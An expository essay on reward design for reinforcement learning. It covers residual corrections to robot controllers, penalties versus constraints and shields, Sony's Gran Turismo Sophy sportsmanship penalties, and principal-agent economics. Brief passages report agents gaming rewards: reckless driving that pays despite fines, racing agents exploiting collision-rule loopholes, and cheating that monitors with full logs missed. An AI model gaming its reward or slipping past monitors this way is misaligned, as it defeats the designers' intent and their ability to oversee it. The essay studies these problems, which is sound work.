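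Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, 2018) trained a correction to a handwritten controller on a real robot arm, which had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The handwritten controller alone succeeded in all 20 attempts when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they might be twisted by 20 degrees. After about three hours of training, the corrected controller succeeded in 15 of 20. It had learned to nudge the blocks into line, which is difficult to program by hand. An agent trained without the handwritten controller learned more slowly and ended up performing worse.

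Johannink and colleagues present this as an alternative to shaping. They point out that a designer who rewards every step of a task has effectively written a policy into the reward, and that getting the rewards right can be as hard as writing the policy. If so, it makes sense to write the policy directly and let training correct it. Their own reward was dense, though, since it depended at every step on the distance to the goal and the tilt of the standing blocks.

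*Residual Policy Learning* (Tom Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) rewarded simulated robots only for success. In one task, a robot had to use a hook to drag a block to a target. A handwritten policy was nearly perfect with accurate sensors but succeeded only about 15% of the time with added noise. Learning a correction to that policy raised the success rate to about 80%, while an agent that learned from scratch almost never succeeded. In another task, picking up a cube and moving it, learning a correction led to a perfect score with roughly a tenth of the training required to learn from scratch.

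The controller might have helped merely by showing the agent some successes. To test this, Tom Silver and colleagues trained another agent that sometimes used the handwritten controller to explore but had to learn a complete policy of its own. On the noisy hook task, this agent started to succeed only after 5 million steps. They suggest that correcting a policy may be easier than learning one.

The correction started at zero, so the robot began with exactly the controller's skill. Performance still sometimes dropped early in training, because the agent's poor value estimates led it to make bad corrections.

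### Corrections for pretrained robots

Many robots now start with a large neural network trained on human demonstrations. Some of these networks are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply directly to such large networks, so researchers often freeze the large network and train a small one to correct its output.

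Ankile, Jiang and colleagues did this on a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025). The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Robot practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a woolly ball in a box | 14% | 64% | About 15 minutes |
| Passing a package between hands | 23% | 64% | About 76 minutes |

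These are large gains for so little practice, and the researchers tested carefully, running both policies from identical starting positions without knowing which was which. But they acknowledge that the method can't discover a fundamentally different strategy from the one in the frozen network. If the demonstrators always picked up the ball from above, the robot will probably get better at that and never learn to scoop it.

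The frozen network also kept the robot's movements gentle, because the human demonstrators had moved gently. The reward didn't include this requirement. Ankile and colleagues report that policies trained without the frozen network became faster but too aggressive for a real robot.

Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*, trained corrections entirely in simulation, then used them on a real arm. Average success over five tasks rose from 42% to 76%, with 20 attempts per task. The gains ranged from 3 extra successes at standing a cup upright to 10 at lifting a cube. The corrections could fix small errors but couldn't help in situations far outside the original model's training. The training also rewarded stages such as reaching, grasping and carrying, so the reward still included hints despite the knowledge built into the controller.

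The smaller the corrections an agent can make, the more closely it must follow the base model. *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) multiplies the corrections by 0.1. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) limits their size and applies them only when a learned value estimate predicts enough benefit. These limits protect the robot from bad corrections early in training, but they also make the base model's mistakes harder to correct.

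*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the agent replace the imitation policy's action with its own instead of adding a correction to it. This method worked better than corrections in that paper's experiments but worse on Ankile and colleagues' harder simulated tasks, so more freedom isn't always an advantage when practice is limited.

Another way is to retrain the base. Kim and colleagues collected successful runs with the corrections switched on and trained the original model on them, which improved it more than training it on its own uncorrected runs. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses a similar cycle. The built-in knowledge then stays fixed for only one round, so small corrections could in principle add up over several rounds to behavior very different from the original.

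### A built-in rhythm

Walking is repetitive, and a designer can build that repetition into the policy without specifying each movement. In *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019) gave a four-legged robot a program that swings its legs in a regular cycle. At every step, the learned policy sets the cycle's frequency, the stride length and the walking height, and adds a correction to each of eight leg positions. The reward depends only on how closely the robot matches a requested speed.

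The policy can be very simple because the program generates the rhythm. It has seven inputs: four readings of the robot's tilt and rotation, the requested speed, and two numbers for the current point in the cycle. With 11 outputs, a policy that only multiplies and adds needs 7 × 11 = 77 adjustable numbers. It learned to walk at different speeds in fewer than 1,000 simulated runs. Without the rhythm program, the same algorithms produced policies that could walk but couldn't fully keep up with changes in the requested speed.

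The learned gaits usually resembled the built-in one, which Iscen and colleagues consider an advantage because it discourages movements that work only in a simulator. All the slow-walking policies they tried worked on the real robot. But the agent didn't have to follow the rhythm it was given. It largely overrode a crude bounding rhythm with its corrections and moved forward in jumps. They contrast this with an earlier design in which the rhythm was fixed, so the agent could learn only gaits close to it.

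### Which beliefs can experience correct?

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per second, and its designer believes it should pass a table on the left, which takes 12 seconds. The table below shows which way the robot will go after thorough training if the route on the right actually takes 10 seconds, and if it takes 8 seconds.

| How the designer builds in the belief | Right takes 10 seconds | Right takes 8 seconds |
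|---|---|---|
| The robot starts with a policy of going left | Right | Right |
| A base controller steers left, with unlimited corrections | Right | Right |
| A bonus of 3 points for going left | Left | Right |
| A base controller steers left, with corrections too small to reverse it | Left | Left |
| The robot has no action for going right | Left | Left |

A restricted action space constrains an agent more than a hint in the reward, which the agent can ignore when another option earns more reward. Suppose a robot loses one point per second, and a bonus for going left makes the left route worth −9. The robot will prefer the left route to a 10-second route on the right, but not to an 8-second one. If it can't go right, it will go left even if the right route takes one second. An initial policy is also less binding than a restricted action space, because the agent can unlearn it.

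Removing an action follows the letter of the maxim, because the reward still states only what to achieve. But one of the main reasons for the maxim is that an agent can't correct a mistaken hint in the reward through experience, and it can't restore a missing action that way either. Removing actions or tightly limiting the agent's corrections to a built-in controller is therefore a poor substitute for the initial policy or value function that the textbook's footnote recommends.

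Restrictions do avoid the other main problem with hints, that an agent may collect them instead of reaching the goal. An agent with fewer actions may do worse, but its reward still favors the best result available to it. Its return also still accurately measures success, although it doesn't show what the agent could have achieved with more freedom. Singh, Barto and colleagues knew about the missing 6% only because they had also trained an unrestricted agent.

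A designer who is unsure should leave the agent a way around the built-in knowledge, for example by keeping the low-level actions available or raising the limit on corrections as the agent improves. The way around matters less when the restriction excludes only behaviour that nobody wants. Most of the policies unavailable to the robot in the two rooms, for example, would have driven it into a wall.

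## Do forbidden means belong in the reward?

A family that wants its cleaning robot not to break the vase could penalize the robot for breaking it, set a limit on breakages, or install something that stops the robot before it does. The maxim permits the penalty, because the family cares about the vase for its own sake. But the reward may still not be the best place for the rule, because an agent trained on a penalty will break the rule whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

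### What a reward for the task leaves out

One argument for putting prohibitions in the reward is that an agent rewarded only for its task may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain, because nothing else affects its reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest way. They call this kind of damage a negative side effect.

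*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test problems, points out that people who set a goal usually want it achieved within safety constraints they don't state. On this view, a prohibition is part of the goal that was left unstated, so adding it makes the reward more accurate.

The vase is only one of many things the robot could damage. It could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can list every possibility. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real case from Florida, where a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. A rule against this would be uncontroversial, but a designer would have to foresee the problem to write it.

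A designer might instead penalize all change. Amodei and colleagues go through several versions of this idea and find a fault in each:

| What the designer penalizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Any difference from how the room was at the start | The robot also resists changes that people make |
| Any difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing | "Doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box |
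| The robot's power to influence its surroundings | The robot may destroy the vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it |

The first two also depend on how the designer measures change. For example, a spinning fan could count as changing constantly or not at all. Amodei and colleagues think an agent might learn a general penalty from many tasks, because knocking over furniture is bad in nearly all of them. Until that works reliably, designers have to name most of what they want to protect.

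### A penalty is a price

A designer who has thought of the right rule still has to decide how much to charge for breaking it. Suppose a robot makes 10 deliveries an hour by keeping to the path, or 12 by crossing a flower bed 4 times. If each delivery earns $v$ points and each crossing costs $p$, the robot will keep to the path only if

$$10v > 12v - 4p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{v}{2}$$

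To keep the robot off the flowers, the penalty has to exceed 0.5 points when a delivery earns 1 point, and 1.5 points when a delivery earns 3. If a designer set the penalty at 1 when deliveries earned 1 point, the robot would avoid the flowers. Suppose someone later raised the reward to 3 points because deliveries had become more urgent, but left the penalty at 1. The robot would then earn 32 points an hour by crossing the flowers and 30 by keeping to the path, so it would learn to cross.

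OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the same problem for a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. OpenAI reports seeing agents behave this way in training.

Sometimes the designer wants to put a price on crossing. If each crossing does 30 cents' worth of damage and each delivery earns the owner a euro, the two extra deliveries bring in 2 euros and cause 1.20 euros of damage, so the robot should cross. But if the flowers belong to a neighbour who hasn't agreed to this, the owner wants the robot to stay out however much the deliveries earn.

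If the penalty is huge, the robot may learn never to leave the depot, just as the cleaning robot may stay on its charger.

### A limit instead of a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer keeps the cost of forbidden conduct separate from the reward and sets a limit on it. The agent's task is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_c$ is its expected total cost, such as the number of crossings per hour, and $d$ is the limit. A common method trains the agent on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as training goes on:

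$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[J_c(\pi) - d]\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast.

Suppose the limit is zero crossings, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. While the robot crosses 4 times an hour, each update adds 0.4 to the multiplier. With 1 point per delivery, the second update raises the multiplier to 0.8, which is above 0.5, so the robot goes back to the path. With 3 points per delivery, this takes four updates and the multiplier stops at 1.6, and the designer doesn't have to calculate either value.

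This method doesn't really take the prohibition out of the reward, because the agent still trains on a penalty. But the designer now chooses the result, and the algorithm finds the penalty that produces it.

The limit also applies to an average. If the designer allows 1 crossing an hour, the robot can meet the limit by crossing 4 times in one hour and not at all in the next three, which gives it an average of 10.5 deliveries an hour. Limiting only the average may be acceptable for flowers but not for a serious accident. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) mentions stricter versions, which limit the probability of a high total cost or the average cost of the worst outcomes.

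One argument for specifying safety separately from the task is that nobody can check before training whether a given penalty will produce the required level of safety. Another is that a separate rule is easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but the rule "do not hit people" applies to both.

Critics object that a designer can get the cost wrong as easily as the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from human judgments, as they can learn rewards. This is a fair reply to the charge that someone has to write every cost by hand. But a limit on broken vases doesn't protect the furniture, so listing side effects is as hard for limits as for penalties.

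### Do limits work in practice?

Ray and colleagues tested limits in 18 simulated environments. Three kinds of robot had to reach places, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding things such as fragile objects and moving obstacles. The limit was an average of 25 time steps with unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode. The researchers ran two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a multiplier. They also ran CPO, another constrained method, which calculates a new penalty at every update. The scores are relative to PPO without a limit.

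| Method | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The multiplier kept the robots close to the limit, but they lost most of their return. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the unconstrained robots had earned part of their return by driving through hazards. But the four-legged robot achieved almost nothing with a limit, even though it could learn to walk and do its tasks without one.

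The unconstrained agents received no penalty for unsafe contact, so the experiment doesn't compare a limit with a well-chosen fixed penalty. It also shows that a limit doesn't make training itself safe. As Ray and colleagues note, algorithms like these have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find good fixed penalties. They were working on video game characters at Ubisoft. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, in every combination.

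| Rules | Training runs | Runs that kept the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A finer search or an experienced designer might have found combinations that worked. But each new rule multiplies the number of combinations by seven, so trial and error soon requires a very large number of attempts.

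Roy and colleagues propose that designers limit how often a forbidden event happens, for example by letting the agent step on lava at most 1% of the time. Such a limit is easy to understand, whereas a designer can't interpret a penalty of 0.25 without knowing the size of every other reward. But while the agent is breaking several rules, the multipliers on those rules can grow until the task has almost no influence on training. Roy and colleagues therefore treat success at the task as another requirement, with a multiplier that can also grow.

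*GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym to compare more algorithms under the same conditions. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that most research on constrained learning still deals with a single constraint, and again recommends specifying many requirements at once as yes-or-no events with limits.

### Rules that no reward can express

For some rules, no choice of penalties works. Simple arithmetic shows why none works for Abel and colleagues' rule that an agent must take different actions in two situations.

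We call the situations A and B and assume for simplicity that the agent visits each once per episode, whatever it does. Action 1 earns $w$ in A and $y$ in B, while action 2 earns $x$ in A and $z$ in B.

| Action in A | Action in B | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | $w + z$ |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | $x + y$ |
| 1 | 1 | No | $w + y$ |
| 2 | 2 | No | $x + z$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $w + x + y + z$, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies return 10 and no policy returns more, the unacceptable ones must also return 10 each. Giving the acceptable policies different returns doesn't help, because with equal totals they can't both return more than each unacceptable policy.

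A more familiar rule of this kind is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. The designer can get acceptable behaviour by rewarding only one direction, but then moving consistently in any other direction earns no reward, even though the rule allows it.

A reward can express other rules only partly. Suppose a robot may use a shortcut in the morning or in the afternoon, but not both. A penalty of 1 per use gives a return of 0 for never using it, −1 for using it once and −2 for using it twice, which correctly ranks the forbidden policy last. But a robot that maximizes this reward will never use the shortcut, even though the designer allows it once a day.

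Limits do a little better. In the example with two situations, the designer could require the agent to use each action at most once per episode on average. Of the four policies in the table, only the two acceptable ones meet both limits. But an agent that chooses its action by coin toss in each situation also meets them, and it breaks the rule half the time.

Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setup, some of the sets had no matching reward. This suggests the problem also arises outside contrived examples, though real designers don't choose their rules at random.

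All these results concern rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If the agent in B could also observe what it had done in A, the designer could penalize it for doing the same thing again. So an agent may need a record of its past actions before it can learn certain rules from a reward.

### Restraining bolts and shields

The method in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) supplies such a record from outside the agent. An authority separate from the agent's designer writes rules in a logic that can describe the order of events. A program tracks the agent's progress on each rule, passes this information to the agent, and gives an extra reward when the agent satisfies the rule.

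For example, a robot at a party earns reward for serving drinks and snacks. It can't recognise individual guests or remember who has had what. The authority adds a rule that every guest must get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors must not get alcohol. The bolt has its own information about who the guests are, their ages and what they have received. The robot receives only a number that marks the current stage of the rule, which is enough for it to learn what to do next.

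The same bolt can work for different agents. De Giacomo and colleagues applied a single bolt to two versions of Breakout, a video game in which a player removes bricks by hitting them with a ball. One agent could only move its paddle, while the other could also shoot at the bricks. Both learned to clear the columns from left to right, as the rule required.

The rule comes from outside the agent, but it still acts through the reward. De Giacomo and colleagues promise only that the agent will conform to it as much as possible. If the reward for each glass of wine served were large enough, the party robot could still get more reward by serving a minor than by refusing.

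A shield removes this possibility by checking each action before the agent takes it and replacing any that would break a rule. Ray and colleagues mention methods that substitute the closest action predicted to be safe, and others in which a person overrides the agent. A shield that blocked entry to the flower bed would stop the robot whether a delivery earned 1 point or 1,000.

Like the restricted action spaces in robotics, a shield can't be unlearned, which helps when the designer wants to forbid something. But the shield has to predict correctly which actions will break the rule, and Ray and colleagues warn that these methods can be sensitive to how the designer defines the actions. A simple shield would also keep the robot out of the flower bed even when it needed to swerve around a child. And if the shield failed, a robot rewarded only for deliveries would not have learned to avoid the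 bed, which is a good reason to use a penalty as well.

### Teaching a racing program sportsmanship

All these methods need someone to define the forbidden conduct, and Sony AI found this very hard with Gran Turismo Sophy, its program that plays the racing game. Drivers may touch each other's cars by accident but may not gain an advantage by ramming. Human stewards judge each incident in context. The program could detect contact with another car but not who was to blame.

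Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes an agent whose first version received a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it, and became too cautious. It braked near other cars and gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large penalties. That agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove around alone.

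The team then tried to penalize only the collisions the program caused. The team didn't have enough labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so it wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the program hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public race in July 2021, the program was pushing opponents out of the way, and test drivers said the stewards would disqualify it.

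The final reward combined three penalties. A small penalty for any collision closed the loopholes. A second penalty, for hitting a car from behind, grew with the square of the difference in speed. On the fastest track, a third applied to collisions that were probably the program's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that raising the penalty for all collisions on that track had made the program very timid.

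The small penalty punished the program for some accidents that were entirely another driver's fault, so it didn't describe what the team wanted. It was still useful because it was hard to exploit. A limit on unfair collisions would have needed the same definition of blame that the team had failed to write.

Four copies of the program lost to four leading human players in July, 86 points to 70, and won the October rematch 104 to 52. On the fastest track in October, the copies received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties in later tests, the program became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it far too unsportsmanlike.

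The reward only partly determined how the program drove. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents that practised against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive, even though Sony AI had changed only the opponents.

The team also judged sportsmanship separately from the reward. It saved many versions of the program during training and compared their speed and collisions. A committee reviewed the results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists and reported on the programs' behaviour. These people could recognise fouls and reject a version that the written penalties had failed to correct.

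## What does economics say about paying for results or for conduct?

Employers face much the same choice as people who design rewards. A shop owner can pay an assistant a share of the sales, which rewards results, or a fixed wage for following instructions, which rewards conduct. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal (the employer) hires an agent (the worker), can't fully observe what the agent does, and must decide what to base the pay on. The best choice depends mainly on how well the employer can measure results and on whether the employer or the worker knows more about the job.

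### How large a share of the output?

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the standard model. A worker chooses an effort $e$ and produces output $x = e + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck, with mean 0 and variance $v$. The employer sees only the output and pays a fixed amount $\beta$ plus a share $\alpha$ of the output.

Suppose effort costs the worker $ce^2/2$. The worker also dislikes risk, which makes an uncertain income worth less to them by $r/2$ times its variance. The variance of the pay is $\alpha^2 v$, so the job is worth

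$$\alpha e + \beta - \frac{c e^2}{2} - \frac{r\alpha^2 v}{2}$$

The worker gets the most from it by choosing $e = \alpha/c$. The employer keeps $(1-\alpha)e - \beta$ on average. Since $\beta$ only divides the gains between the two, the best share is the one that makes their joint gain largest:

$$\frac{\alpha}{c} - \frac{\alpha^2}{2c} - \frac{r\alpha^2 v}{2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

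$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + rcv}$$

With $r = 2$ and $c = 1$, the results are:

| Variance of luck | Best share of output | Effort | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

If a worker in the first row received the whole output, effort would rise to 1. But the risk would then be as bad for the worker as a certain loss of 2, which is 2.5 times what the extra effort produces.

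A worker who doesn't mind risk ($r = 0$) should receive the whole output, however noisy it is, and pay the employer a fixed fee. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that the employer then gains nothing from monitoring what the worker does.

A fixed share is also hard to game. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Once the target is met, or clearly out of reach, the salesperson may delay sales to get a head start on next month. With a fixed share, the salesperson earns the same from a sale whenever it happens.

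### When evidence about conduct helps

Most workers do mind risk. For them, *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that an extra piece of information can improve a contract if and only if it provides evidence about the worker's conduct that the output doesn't already provide. Even very noisy information can help, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use.

For example, the employer of the worker in the first row could add a supervisor's estimate of effort with a variance of 18, nine times that of output. The best combined measure puts a weight of 0.9 on output and 0.1 on the estimate, and has a variance of 1.8. The best share then rises from 0.2 to about 0.22, and the joint gain rises by about 9%. If supervision costs more than this increase in the joint gain, the employer is better off without it. To save money, the employer could investigate only after bad results,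 or at random.

Information about luck also helps in setting pay. Holmström describes a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns come from a part he can't control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the repairman should be paid more for the same running time when it was that part.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists believe this principle to be the most robust result in the field. In this model, an employer who cares only about output gains by paying partly for effort. That need not contradict the maxim, because the model has only one kind of effort and more of it always produces more. The employer therefore can't be wrong about how to do the job, which is the main danger of a solution hint.

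### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Real jobs usually involve several tasks, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows how much this matters. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure.

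Suppose a teacher is content to work 8 hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides the time. The value of her work to her pupils is the number of hours she spends on tested skills multiplied by the number she spends on everything else. The school asks her to divide her time equally, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. If it adds even a small bonus for test scores, she gains by spending every hour on tested skills. Even if the bonus leads her to work 9 hours, the value falls to 9 × 0 = 0.

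Holmström and Milgrom prove that when a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, "even if the contractor is risk neutral". The proof assumes that an hour spent on punctuality is as tiring as an hour spent on detail, and that the job is worthless if the builder neglects the details. Under milder assumptions, the best contract may reduce the bonus rather than eliminate it.

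The result also depends on people doing some useful work without a bonus. If the teacher worked only when the school paid her for each task, she would do nothing on a fixed salary.

Another remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. Employers can also restrict what workers do. Holmström and Milgrom predict that rules against private activities at work will be strictest where performance is hardest to measure, because pay then does little to keep workers' attention on the job.

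They also use the theory to explain why fast-food companies pay the people who run their restaurants so differently. Franchisees own their restaurants and pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees bear the loss if they neglect a restaurant's long-term value. Managers might not, so a large bonus for this month's sales could lead them to neglect it.

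In his lecture, Holmström gives two cases where strong incentives went wrong. Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from the accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools.

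In the maxim's terms, a new bank account was a solution hint, because the bank wanted accounts only for the profit they usually bring. Test scores were meant to measure the result itself but measured only part of it. Rewarding results instead of hints would have helped the bank more than the schools.

### When the worker knows best

The basic formula predicts that workers get a smaller share of output in riskier jobs. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, found little support for this. Of eleven studies of executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no clear relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for a share of the crop, found that they kept a larger share where returns were more uncertain.

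Prendergast's explanation is that employers in uncertain settings often don't know what the worker should be doing. He describes a construction company that knows how to do business in Canada but not in Armenia. It makes most decisions about its Canadian projects at headquarters and pays the manager in Canada a salary with a small bonus. It lets the manager in Armenia decide what to do and ties that manager's pay to the project's profit.

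Suppose a worker can take on one of two projects. Their values are normally distributed with the same average and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The worker can see which is better, but the employer can't. If the employer chooses, the expected value is just the average. If the worker chooses and is paid by output, the expected value is higher by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

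If measuring output costs 300 euros more than checking that the worker is busy, paying for output is worthwhile once $\sigma$ exceeds about 530 euros. With three projects to choose from, the gain is about $0.85\,\sigma$, so the threshold falls to about 355 euros. This ignores any small preference the worker has for one project over another. The workers in this model don't mind risk, so the benefit of paying for output comes entirely from using what they know.

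*Specific knowledge and performance measurement* (Raith, 2008) combines this argument with the one about risk. Paying for conduct exposes workers to the least risk, but workers have an incentive to use their knowledge efficiently only when they are paid for output. It is generally best to pay for both.

This is the economists' version of the maxim: reward the result and let the person who knows the job choose the method. It applies only when the worker knows more than the employer. In machine learning, the agent may start out knowing much less than its designer and end up knowing more, as AlphaZero did in chess. So who knows more at the start matters less than who will know more after training, and whether the agent can learn that much without hints.

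Prendergast's argument also depends on a reliable measure of output. If a hospital pays surgeons by how many of their patients survive, the surgeons may avoid the riskiest patients. Colleagues would probably notice this with a routine operation such as removing an appendix, but it is harder to detect with experimental surgery. If cheating gets easier fast enough as uncertainty rises, the conclusion reverses, and the employer should pay for conduct in the most uncertain jobs.

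### What happened when employers and schools tried it

Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, a company that installs car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, the company switched from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay for each unit of work. Output per worker rose by 44%, and profits rose too. According to *Safelight Autoglass*, a set of teaching slides from MIT Sloan, about half of the gain came from the same workers producing more and half from the company attracting better ones.

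The company chose when to switch to piece rates, so this wasn't a randomised experiment, and other changes may have contributed to the gain. In an earlier version of the study, Lazear put the gain at between 20% and 36%, depending on what he held constant. Even 20% is large, but the job suits piece rates unusually well because the company can easily count windscreens.

Paying schoolchildren gave much weaker results. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports randomised trials in more than 200 schools in three American cities. Dallas schools paid second graders $2 for each book they read if they passed a short test on it (Nevada Policy, *Student Incentives*, 2024). New York schools paid pupils for results on practice tests during the year, and Chicago schools paid them for grades.

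Fryer then looked at scores on state tests, for which no pupils received money. In each city, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The only statistically significant effect was among English-speaking pupils in Dallas. The trials were too small to rule out gains that would have justified the cost.

An earlier version, Fryer (2010), made the bolder claim that paying for "inputs" such as reading raised achievement, while paying for outputs such as test results didn't. Fryer and Allan (2011), covering experiments in five cities, likewise reported modest gains from paying for reading or homework. The three-city results only weakly support this contrast.

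Fryer's proposed explanation is still plausible. Interviews and similar evidence suggested that pupils liked the rewards but had little idea how to turn effort into better scores. If so, they were much like a robot arm that earns a point only for getting a key into a lock. Telling them to read a book gave them a task they already knew how to do.

*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) tests the two kinds of pay more directly, in maternity care in India. Some providers could earn bonuses for following recommended treatment, and others for their patients' health. Both contracts reduced heavy bleeding after birth by similar amounts.

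Providers did equally well whatever their qualifications when the bonus was for following recommendations, but those with advanced qualifications may have done better when it was for health. This fits Prendergast's and Raith's argument, since better-trained providers are more likely to know what to do when the standard treatment isn't enough. The evidence for the difference is tentative, though. The recommended treatments also reflected a good deal of medical knowledge, and paying for conduct would probably have done worse if the recommendations had been poor. In an earlier summary of the project, Mohanan and colleagues suggest that paying for health may be better when the payer can't easily check what providers do or doesn't know what works locally.

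### Which of these lessons apply to AI training?

The argument about risk doesn't apply to a standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises its average return and so needs no compensation for a reward that varies with luck. In the formula, $r$ is 0, so the best share is 1. The agent also can't refuse the job, and effort doesn't reduce its return unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

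Noise still slows training, because the agent needs more attempts to find out which actions helped when luck strongly affects each result. Averaging over 100 independent attempts reduces the variance to a hundredth, but running that many is easy only in a simulator and slow on a real robot. Information about conduct can therefore help by speeding up learning, a benefit that isn't in Holmström's model. The simulated glider, for example, learned quickly once it got a reward every second and not only at the end of the flight.

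A company can record every command that an AI system runs, which few employers could do with a person, but it may still fail to recognise which commands were acceptable. The monitors in Zhong and colleagues' experiments missed many cases of cheating even though they had the full records.

The problem of unmeasured tasks carries over most directly to training models, because it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. If a reward covers only whether a program passes its tests, training doesn't encourage a model to keep the code readable. Training may even make the code less readable if that helps to pass the tests.

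The economists' main remedy, weaker incentives, is much less useful here. Prendergast gives an example in which a worker can raise measured output either by working or by manipulating the figures. Working costs $ce^2/2$ and manipulating the figures by an amount $b$ costs $Kb^2/2$. Even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best share is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + c/K}$$

If manipulation takes the worker as much effort as real work, the best share is one half. If it takes nine times as much, the best share is 0.9. A smaller share reduces manipulation because the worker weighs the pay against the effort of manipulating. But if an AI agent has no such effort to weigh, halving all its rewards leaves its best policy unchanged, including any cheating.

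A fixed wage also has no good equivalent in AI training, because an agent that gets the same reward for everything can't learn from it. A pretrained language model is a partial exception. Like the teacher, it does some useful work without further reward, so its designers can stop training before the reward influences it much. The other remedies transfer more easily. Designers can make manipulation harder, forbid some actions, or give tasks that are hard to measure reliably to a separate system.

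### Contracts with gaps

In theory, an employer could write a complete contract that specifies what the worker should do in every situation. Real contracts are usually, and perhaps always, incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation or describe exactly what they would want in each. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a reward that differs from what people value is incomplete in much the same way.

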